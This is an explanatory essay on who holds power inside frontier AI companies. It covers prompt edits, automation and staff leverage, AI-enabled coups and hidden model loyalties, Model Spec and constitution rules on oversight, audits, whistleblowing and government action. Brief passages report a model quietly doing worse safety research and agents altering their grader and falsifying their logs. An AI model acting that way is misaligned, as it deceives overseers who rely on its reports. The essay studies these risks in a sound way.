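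The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI knew it had a problem. Its fastest remedy was to edit the system prompt, the same kind of change that caused xAI's worst embarrassments, and staff did so late that night to limit the damage while they prepared to restore the old model. The restoration began on Monday and took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid breaking anything else.

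OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment and user data look good. It also promised to announce small updates, since it had not announced this one. The first promise gives testers' judgment more weight, but someone at OpenAI still has to decide when a tester's concern is strong enough to stop a launch.

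### What would have stopped each change?

The February and May edits were failures of access. A second-person approval rule that no engineer could switch off would probably have stopped the February edit, and the May edit too unless the second person was in on it. In July the same rule would have helped only if it covered the surrounding code and the reviewer knew that old instructions were still there. At OpenAI the reviewers did notice something, so adding more reviewers would have made little difference unless their objections could block the launch.

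Internal review does not restrain an owner. xAI's reviewers work for a company Musk controls, and he could change the review rules or replace the reviewers. Publishing the prompt is a better check, because customers and journalists can object to a line that no employee dares to question. Journalists noticed xAI's July 4 instructions in the published prompt before Grok's worst replies appeared.

But a patient owner could avoid the prompt altogether. AI Futures Project notes that training is too slow and fiddly to suit an impulsive executive, but a company with a long-term plan to manipulate opinion could train the slant into the model, where it would be subtler and no published prompt would reveal it. The group therefore wants developers to publish the document that sets out a model's intended values, and the law to protect employees who report that their company is secretly training the model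 to follow a different one. Kim says he raised his concerns with his supervisors, xAI's lawyers and Musk, so his case could show how well California law already protects an employee who complains inside the company.

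## What changes when AI does the employees' work?

Executives need staff to carry out their decisions. The people who write the code and run the training can refuse or leave together, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in November 2023, so executives have to consider what their staff will accept. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. If executives come to depend on a smaller staff, fewer people will be able to restrain them.

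The evidence that AI can do this work has grown quickly. METR estimates how long a task can be, in hours of a skilled person's time, before a model fails more than half the time. Its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) puts public models at up to 27 hours on software tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR found the figure doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach a full working month in under ten months, though companies would still need people who can identify the failures, since models would fail about half the time on tasks of that length.

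In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew conclusions from them. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. Deciding which experiments are worth running had looked safer from automation.

### Who loses leverage, and who gains it

Suppose a walkout would cost a company $450 billion and management thinks there is an even chance of one. Management should accept any demand that costs less than $225 billion. Now suppose AI agents could keep most of the work going, so that a walkout would cost only $100 billion. Suppose also that rivals need fewer engineers, so staff have fewer places to go and the chance of a walkout falls to one in five. Management should now refuse any demand that costs more than $20 billion.

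Employment figures don't yet show AI companies managing with fewer people. OpenAI has more than ten times as many employees as in 2023, so it has used AI to do more work with more staff. Employees' leverage can still fall as headcount rises, because each person matters less and a larger staff is harder to organize.

Employees will not all lose power equally. Suppose AI does 95 percent of the work on a new model, and fifty senior researchers do an essential part of the rest. They could stop the project by leaving, and they could agree on a demand much more easily than thousands of employees could. But they would also be cheaper to satisfy. Paying each of them $100 million to stay would cost $5 billion, which is only about $476,000 per person if shared among all 10,500 employees. The researchers with the most leverage would then have the most money at stake in the company's success. The *TasteVal*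 results suggest that their advantage may not last either.

The effect of automation also depends on whom the staff are restraining. In 2023 OpenAI's employees overruled the board on behalf of the chief executive. If the three remaining directors could have relied on AI agents and about twenty employees to carry on the company's research, they might have held out. Automation helps whoever can direct the agents, which could be a board using its legal rights. But directors do not usually have production access or allocate the chips, so they would need people inside the company to act for them, which an executive already has.

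### The scenario in "AI-Enabled Coups"

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) extend the argument about replaceable staff to coups. They ask whether a small group, or even one person, could seize a country using AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. The report, published by the research group Forethought, lists leaders of frontier AI projects among the most likely plotters, along with heads of state and military officials.

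The first danger is an AI workforce loyal to a few leaders. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the fact that even dictators rely on other people to keep power. Suppose a plot needs fifty people, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one exposes the plot is 92 percent. If AI lets the plotters manage with five people, the chance falls to 23 percent. Using a thousand copies of one model adds very little to that chance, because they will probably all respond in the same way.

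Hidden loyalties are the second danger. Someone with access to training could make a model serve him while it appears to serve the company or government that uses it. According to AI Futures Project, the number of people involved in retraining makes it hard for anyone to slip in a change, but this safeguard weakens as AI takes over their jobs. A model with a hidden loyalty could also pass it on to its successors if it helps train them.

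The third is exclusive access. Senior people in a company or government could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to gain power until a coup became possible. A developer's staff already have access to models deployed internally before anyone outside does, and executives can restrict that access to a smaller group.

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with multiple stakeholders. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Buying from several suppliers is the easiest of these to do, and it limits the damage from a secret loyalty that an audit misses.

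Anyone plotting a coup with AI would need systems that are both extremely capable and reliably obedient, and developers cannot yet guarantee obedience. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power, since the plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it makes a reckless one more dangerous.

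Competition is another obstacle. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have models near the frontier, so none of them has exclusive access to the strongest abilities for long. The scenario depends on one project getting far ahead, perhaps because its AI speeds up the project's research.

Sharing access is a harder remedy to apply, because caution is often a reason to restrict access, as it was when OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities. Wider access makes a coup harder but ordinary misuse easier. Sharing access with overseers, such as a board committee, outside evaluators and government testers, would avoid part of that conflict if they were independent of the executives.

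### How developers write authority into models

Simon described employment as an agreement to obey within an area of acceptance. A developer has to train such an area into a model, whereas a worker brings one to the job.

OpenAI sets it out in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, which it revised on October 29, 2026. The Spec ranks instructions in five levels:

- **Root:** rules that no message can override.
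- **System:** rules that OpenAI sets for a particular product or type of user.
- **Developer:** instructions from businesses that build on the models.
- **User:** instructions from the person using the model, and defaults that he can explicitly change.
- **Guideline:** defaults that give way when the context implies something else.

In the October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a message's authority depends on the channel it arrives through, so an executive typing into an ordinary chat window has the same rank as a customer. OpenAI can send system messages, but root rules come only from the Spec itself. The October 2026 revision left this order essentially unchanged, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026).

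OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec did add a root rule on oversight, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). GPT must cooperate when authorized people monitor, correct, replace or shut it down. It must not hide or falsify relevant information, and it must treat its own judgment as fallible even when it is confident. If it disagrees with an authorized decision, it should object through proper channels where they exist. Mowshowitz points to another new provision, which forbids GPT from getting around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step.

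Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, also ranks the parties that instruct the model. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, gives the order as Anthropic, then operators (the businesses that build on Claude), then users. When they disagree about safety, Anthropic makes the final decision through its official processes. It bases this authority on its legal responsibility for Claude and does not claim special wisdom.

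Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes the company's official processes from the individuals who work there. It gives unauthorized training by someone at the company as an example of a compromised chain of command. If Claude has strong evidence that its chain of command is compromised, it should stop helping and become passive, without deceiving anyone or resisting shutdown. The same applies if Anthropic engages in extreme misconduct through its official processes. But the constitution does not specify whether the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a given decision, so it would be little help to Claude in a dispute among them.

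Anthropic notes that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed the cooperation of many people, who could refuse to help. Replacing those people with AI could remove that check, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse as well. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or other institutions can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. An absolute rule also forbids Claude from helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. The rule and the broader guidance apply to Anthropic too.

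Every copy of a model that has learned this rule should refuse. A plotter therefore could not simply ask another copy, as he might ask another engineer, but he could look for a different model.

### An executive tells a model to skip an approval

Suppose a company's release software requires sign-off from safety staff, and an executive wants to launch a model tonight without their approval. He gives instructions to the AI agent that operates the software. The two texts lead to similar results in three versions of this case.

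| What he tells the agent to do | GPT, under the Model Spec | Claude, under the constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record a sign-off that nobody gave | Refuse, because falsifying the record would mislead authorized overseers | Refuse openly, for much the same reason |
| Record that he is waiving the sign-off, as company rules allow | Raise any concern, then comply | Usually the same, but it may refuse if the release is seriously unethical |
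| Lock the directors out of the company's systems | Refuse, because this obstructs authorized oversight | Refuse, and stop helping altogether if there is strong evidence of a takeover |

In the second version, whether a waiver is legitimate depends on company rules. OpenAI's chief executive or his delegate can approve a release without the Safety Advisory Group, so an honest waiver from him would be legitimate. The agent would have to know who was giving the instruction and what that person was entitled to waive, but often it has only the person's word for both.

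If the executive persists, neither model should go to the press or a regulator on its own initiative, whereas a human employee could resign and tell a reporter why. OpenAI's 2025 edition ruled out whistleblowing as a goal, and Anthropic's constitution rules out unauthorized whistleblowing for now. Anthropic compares Claude to a "conscientious objector", who may refuse but must not use illegitimate means to stop others. *Deconstruct* (2026) criticizes this passage for implying that the model has a conscience.

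The executive could also use a different model. OpenAI's 2025 edition requires the company's publicly deployed models to comply with it, but says that models without the usual restrictions can be very useful for safety testing. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* web page says that some of the company's specialized models do not fully fit the constitution. An executive is more likely than a customer to have access to models like these.

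### Who can rewrite the rules

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). That account describes no role for the board. The approvers are employees, so the chief executive could overrule or replace them.

But he could not get the release out tonight that way. Under the 2025 edition, a model follows the version of the Spec it was trained on and ignores later ones, so a new rule has no effect until OpenAI retrains the model. OpenAI also publishes each edition with a list of changes, which gives outsiders a chance to object, as long as the company trains its models to follow the published text.

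Anthropic calls its constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend, but notes that Anthropic does not address who is in charge of changing it. An essay on the legal site Lawfare argues that the word "constitution" lends the authority of public law to a corporate product that Anthropic ultimately controls. This criticism matters most for the rule against helping Anthropic seize power, because Anthropic can delete that rule. Employees would probably notice and could object, so the rule still depends partly on employees, even though it is meant to replace the check they provide.

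Training does not always produce the behavior a developer specifies. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, which suggests that a model's dispositions can affect its work no matter who gives the instructions. Under both companies' rules, a model that objects to a task should say so, which would let the people in charge answer the objection or give the work to someone else.

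## How can written authority be made to hold?

Written rules have failed inside AI companies because directors lacked information, nobody clearly owned a decision, one employee could change a live product, or staff kept their worries to themselves. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have faced the same problems and have remedies for all of them, though the remedies have sometimes failed.

### When the board does not know

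In 2023 OpenAI's directors had little evidence besides Altman's word about which changes to GPT-4 the joint safety board had approved. Most listed companies employ people to check such claims. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes internal audit as a team that assesses a company's risk management and reports directly to the board, independently of senior management.

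Internal audit is the third line in the Three Lines Model, which is especially common in finance. The people who build and sell the product are the first line and are responsible for its risks. Specialists in areas such as compliance and security are the second line, which helps and challenges the first. Internal auditors do neither job, so they can judge both. When a chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, the head of audit tells it how far to trust that report. An auditor at OpenAI could have read the joint safety board's records and told the directors what that board had approved, without anyone having to accuse Altman of lying.

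Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, although well-run companies may be more likely to pay for good auditors. Audits can fail when management doesn't act on them, as happened at the British bank Barings. In 1994 its auditors warned that Nick Leeson, who ran its trading in Singapore, also ran the office that recorded and settled his trades. Management left him in charge of both, and in 1995 his hidden losses of more than £800 million destroyed the bank.

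The cost and delay of an audit depend on what the auditors examine. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), checking whether a company follows its own release procedure is cheap and causes little delay. Auditing the model itself requires scarce specialists and can hold up a release, and the results go out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards. A check of procedure would have been enough for OpenAI's directors in 2023.

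Schuett concedes that senior management can capture the auditors. A founder who controls the board has little need to capture them. At SpaceX, for example, auditors would report to directors whom Musk can replace.

Outside evaluators are harder for a company to capture, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised them employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

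The most detailed result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. The assessment took only about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, with no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

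METR could publish its conclusions and describe what was missing. When a committee of the British Parliament asked for the omitted material, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused but acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's directors could still ask to see the evidence, so the redactions matter less to them than to the public.

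METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A board that hears only from management would not get that view. But METR published the review 113 days after July 15, too late to affect any decision about those models.

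OpenAI's pilot is narrower. Six people from Apollo Research will work there for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. An outside researcher told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time.

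The strongest objection to embedded evaluators is that a company can hear their findings and ignore them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that they may achieve little if their findings have little influence on real decisions. Money can also compromise them, as it did the auditor Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from the energy company Enron and approved its false accounts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) therefore rules out evaluators who own Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially, though Anthropic still decides whom to invite.

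### When nobody owns the decision

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing the most serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that the process is adequate. Following the code helps a developer show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Gomez and colleagues explain that the results of the checks must go to the board or an equivalent body, but the company chooses who does the checking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

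A company can meet these terms with committees, so it may still be unclear who approved a particular release. When OpenAI explained its flattering GPT-4o update, it wrote that "we" had decided. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person responsible for every consequential decision. A record made before anyone acts would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse course. The public would see a summary, but the names of objectors would stay confidential so that junior staff could object safely.

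Rosenbacke and colleagues also want proof that someone can stop the work. They say a company should show that it has used this power or tested it with independent observers, or else admit that it has done neither. They warn against using the number of stops as a score, since frequent stops may mean careful supervision or poor work beforehand. They think outsiders would learn more from the number of decisions that changed after a challenge.

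The Credit Suisse case shows why the power to stop a company's actions needs testing. The Swiss regulator had broad powers over the bank and raised concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. For AI, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor inside each company, paid from a common fund, who could halt actions on a short published list, such as very large training runs.

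They also ask companies to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. METR's assessment at Anthropic lasted 78 days, and Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. At that pace, one team could finish a similar review of each model before the next arrived. If the gap shrank to 55 days, the team would fall 23 days further behind with every model, and after five models it would be 115 days behind, or about two generations.

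A company could publish names and deadlines next week, and doing so would reveal little to competitors. Accepting a binding stop is much riskier, because the first company to do so might have to wait while its rivals carry on. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that binding stops take effect only after enough companies have signed.

The main argument against naming decision-makers is that it can make them timid, like surgeons who protect their records by turning away the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that reviews should judge how someone decided, given the information available, and ignore the outcome, though they admit that this only partly solves the problem. Their evidence is also weaker than it looks, since they offer their fifty older examples only as illustrations. Three of the four authors work on tools for such reviews, so they have an interest in companies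 adopting them.

### When one insider can act alone

After the unauthorized Grok edits of 2025, xAI promised to have a second person review such changes. Other ordinary controls are needed too. Engineers should get permission to alter the live system only for a particular task, and that permission should expire when the task is done. Every change should go into a log that the person making the change cannot edit. In an emergency one person may need to act alone, but the system can alert colleagues at once and require a review the next day.

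If a company makes 200 changes a day and a proper review takes ten minutes, reviewing them all takes about 33 hours a day, roughly the work of four people. Reviewers in a hurry will approve changes they have barely read, which is the most common way review fails. A company can reduce the load by using automatic tests to clear low-risk changes and keeping human review for changes to system prompts, safety filters and access to the weights.

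American nuclear forces require two people for access to a weapon, and banks have one person enter a payment and another approve it. Barings collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, who controlled both trading and settlement at its Singapore futures business, hid his losses.

AI agents complicate these controls because they make changes too. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that during the 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. A separate system therefore has to write the logs. A second copy of the same model is also a poor reviewer of an agent's changes, because it is likely to miss the same things.

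### When staff are afraid to speak

California's SB 53 was the first American state law written for frontier developers. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which has no whistleblower protections of its own. The table includes the general laws that also apply.

| Law | Who it protects | Which reports | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger or breaches of the act, reported to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company | In force since January 1, 2026 |
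| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Suspected lawbreaking, reported to the government or inside the company | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody specifically | None | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees, former employees and some contractors | Suspected lawbreaking or serious danger to the public, reported to a supervisor or public body | In force |
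| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, former workers, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and directors | Breaches of EU law, reported inside the company or to an authority, and in some cases to the public | In force; has covered the AI Act since August 2, 2026 |

SB 53 also helps keep boards informed, at very little cost to large companies. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must give covered staff an anonymous way to report dangers, send those who report monthly updates on the company's response, and pass the reports to officers and directors at least every quarter.

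SB 53's biggest gap is its definition of which employees it protects. An engineer outside the safety teams who notices a dangerous shortcut may not be covered and may have to rely on general whistleblower law, which requires a reasonable belief that the company is breaking a law. Much of what worries AI staff is legal, so the general law may not protect them if they report it.

European law is broader. The EU's whistleblower directive protects a worker who goes public if the company and the authorities fail to act in time, or if the danger is imminent. If the worker is then dismissed, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. But the directive mainly helps people who work in Europe, and most frontier developers do their core research in the United States.

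Companies object that wider protection makes it easier to leak trade secrets, which is a reasonable concern when the recipient is a journalist or a competitor. Staff complain that the protection is too weak, because a successful lawsuit comes years after they lose their jobs and unvested shares.

Other industries have made it safer to report problems by choosing carefully who receives the reports. American pilots have sent confidential safety reports to NASA since 1976. NASA cannot punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations they report. American nuclear regulations protect workers who raise safety concerns. Schuett suggests that internal auditors could receive such reports at AI companies. NPR reports that in OpenAI's pilot, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before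 any substantive conversation. This rule will probably deter nervous employees from contacting them.

### When the state steps in

The US government can stop a release without holding any position in the company. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. No charter or safety framework gave officials a say in either decision. A June executive order had called for early government access to top models and disclaimed any requirement for a license, but an October analysis on Lawfare describes the result as licensing in practice.

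This is the clearest case of an outsider forcing a frontier developer to withdraw a model, and it took effect far faster than a lawsuit would have. Customers lost the models for 19 days. A bigger problem is that nobody outside government can check how officials use the power. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Officials who don't have to publish their reasons could hold back a model because its maker has annoyed them, even if the model isn't dangerous.

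Bank supervisors have a similar power, but they usually work up to it through known steps, from a letter to the loss of a license. Aviation shows the opposite danger, that a regulator leaves too much of the checking to the company. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing check much of its own 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, relies on the companies' consent. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters. The companies choose their own auditors, who may start work before the minimum standards for internal controls are issued, since those are not due until January 31, 2027.

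In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes something between an official order and a voluntary promise. The government would authorize several private bodies to certify whole companies, not just particular models. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Victims would bear part of the cost because they could not bring those lawsuits against the developer. Developers might also choose the most lenient certifier, and Ball includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to compete.

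### A checklist for outsiders

An outsider can learn a good deal about who holds power in an AI company by asking:

- **Who could dismiss the chief executive on Monday and still have a working company on Friday?** Look at who elects the directors, then at where the staff could go and who supplies the chips.
- **Has anyone stopped something the chief executive wanted?** A pause that he ordered himself doesn't count.
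- **Who tells the board about risk, and can management dismiss that person?**
- **Whose name is on the last major release?** If the company names only a committee, ask who appoints its members.
- **How many people does it take to change the system prompt, and who can waive the rule?**
- **Who can rewrite the safety framework, and has anyone done so just before it would have applied?**
- **Whom does an employee risk angering by talking to an outside evaluator?**
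- **Who outside the company could cut off its money, its chips or its permission to sell?** Check whether they have ever done it.
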